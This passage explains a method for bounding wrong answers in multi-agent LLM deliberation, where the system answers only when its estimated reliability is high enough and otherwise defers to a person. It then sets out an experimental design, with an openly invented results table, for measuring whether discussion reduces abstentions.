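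### Limiting wrong answers across rounds

The second method sets a limit on the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, even if it can stop after any round. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, reduce each discussion to two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one. The system finds the k past discussions with the most similar numbers after the same round and calculates a cautious estimate of its chance of being right:

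L = share that were right − b − √(ln(T·m/δ) / 2k).

The allowance b covers differences between the new discussion and its neighbors. The last term covers chance, where T is the number of rounds, m is the number of values of k that the system tries, and δ is the accepted probability that the estimates are too high. The system uses whichever k gives the highest L. It answers if L is high enough. Otherwise, it continues the discussion or, after the last round, passes the question to a person.

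The operator's limit on wrong answers, β, has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here α is the chance of error the system accepts when it answers, and ε allows for information lost by reducing a discussion to two numbers. Wang and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%. If β is 20%, α is 15%, so the system answers only when L is at least 85%. Suppose 97% of the 512 most similar past discussions ended with the right answer and b is 2%. The allowance for chance is 7.7%, so L is about 87% and the system answers.

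The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- New questions come from the same population as the past ones.
- The system computes its two numbers and its answer only from the discussion so far.
- The allowance b is large enough.
- Reading the full discussion would never show that an answer is more than 2 percentage points less reliable than the two numbers suggest.

The last assumption is hard to accept for groups whose members give in to one another. Two discussions might both end with a 95% average probability for A, one because the agents agreed from the start and the other because two of them abandoned a different answer. If the second kind is much less reliable, nobody could tell from the averages. The limit on wrong answers rises by the probability that an assumption fails.

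The method also needs a lot of past discussions. Even if all 512 neighbors were right and b were zero, L could not exceed 92.3%, so the system can never answer when β is below about 12.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the group gets only about 5% wrong when it answers everything, so the guarantee allows more errors than the group makes without abstaining. Reaching an L of 99% with this formula would take about 30,000 similar discussions, all with right answers. A less conservative formula, like the one for classifiers with no observed errors, would require about 600.

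The method did much better in practice than its guarantee. On some benchmarks, it answered up to 84% of questions and was right on up to 96% of those it answered. On others, it passed the questions to a person. Wrong answers reached only 9–12% of the limit, partly because the researchers chose, for each benchmark, the limit that let the system answer the most training questions while keeping wrong answers to no more than 10% of that limit.

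Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get answers of similar quality at the same coverage by searching for a good threshold on each task. Their method has the advantage of turning a stated limit into a decision rule before the system goes into use.

### Measuring what discussion changes

None of these comparisons directly shows how many abstentions discussion removes. Suppose a prediction market uses a group of agents to settle bets, such as whether a company released a product by 30 June. If agents can answer only yes or no, nobody can tell whether discussion resolved their doubts or they never had any. An experiment could find out as follows:

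1. Include questions that the evidence settles and questions that it doesn't. Let the agents reply "can't tell", and tell them the penalty for an error.
2. Before any discussion, ask each agent in private whether it would answer or abstain, and why. Record its best answer and its confidence even if it abstains.
3. Run every question twice, once with discussion and once with the agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds.
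4. Ask the same private questions afterwards, and record what each agent tells the group separately.
5. Combine the private answers with the same rule in both versions, then compare them at matched coverage, choosing the thresholds on a separate set of questions.

The second run separates the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again. The private answers after discussion show whether an agent has changed its mind or is only going along with the others.

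Here are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| | Answered | Right | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| After discussion | 850 | 700 | 82% |
| Reconsidering alone, with a looser threshold | 850 | 680 | 80% |
| After discussion, with a stricter threshold | 600 | 534 | 89% |

At matched coverage, discussion gives 20 more right answers when the group answers 850 questions and six fewer when it answers 600, although the first two rows suggest that it made the answers less reliable. Discussion might therefore suit an operator who can tolerate some errors better than one who needs high accuracy.

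The results should also include how many questions changed from answered to declined during discussion, and how many changed from declined to answered, because the totals don't show which questions the group declined only after discussion. In those cases, an agent might have pointed out missing evidence.

A thousand questions may be too few to establish a two-point difference. With 850 answers in each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost four points if the two versions used different questions. Using the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but the researchers should still check whether chance could explain a two-point difference.

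They also need a confidence score that still varies after discussion. If the agents nearly always end up unanimous, their level of agreement will be too coarse to match coverage, but their private confidence might still work.
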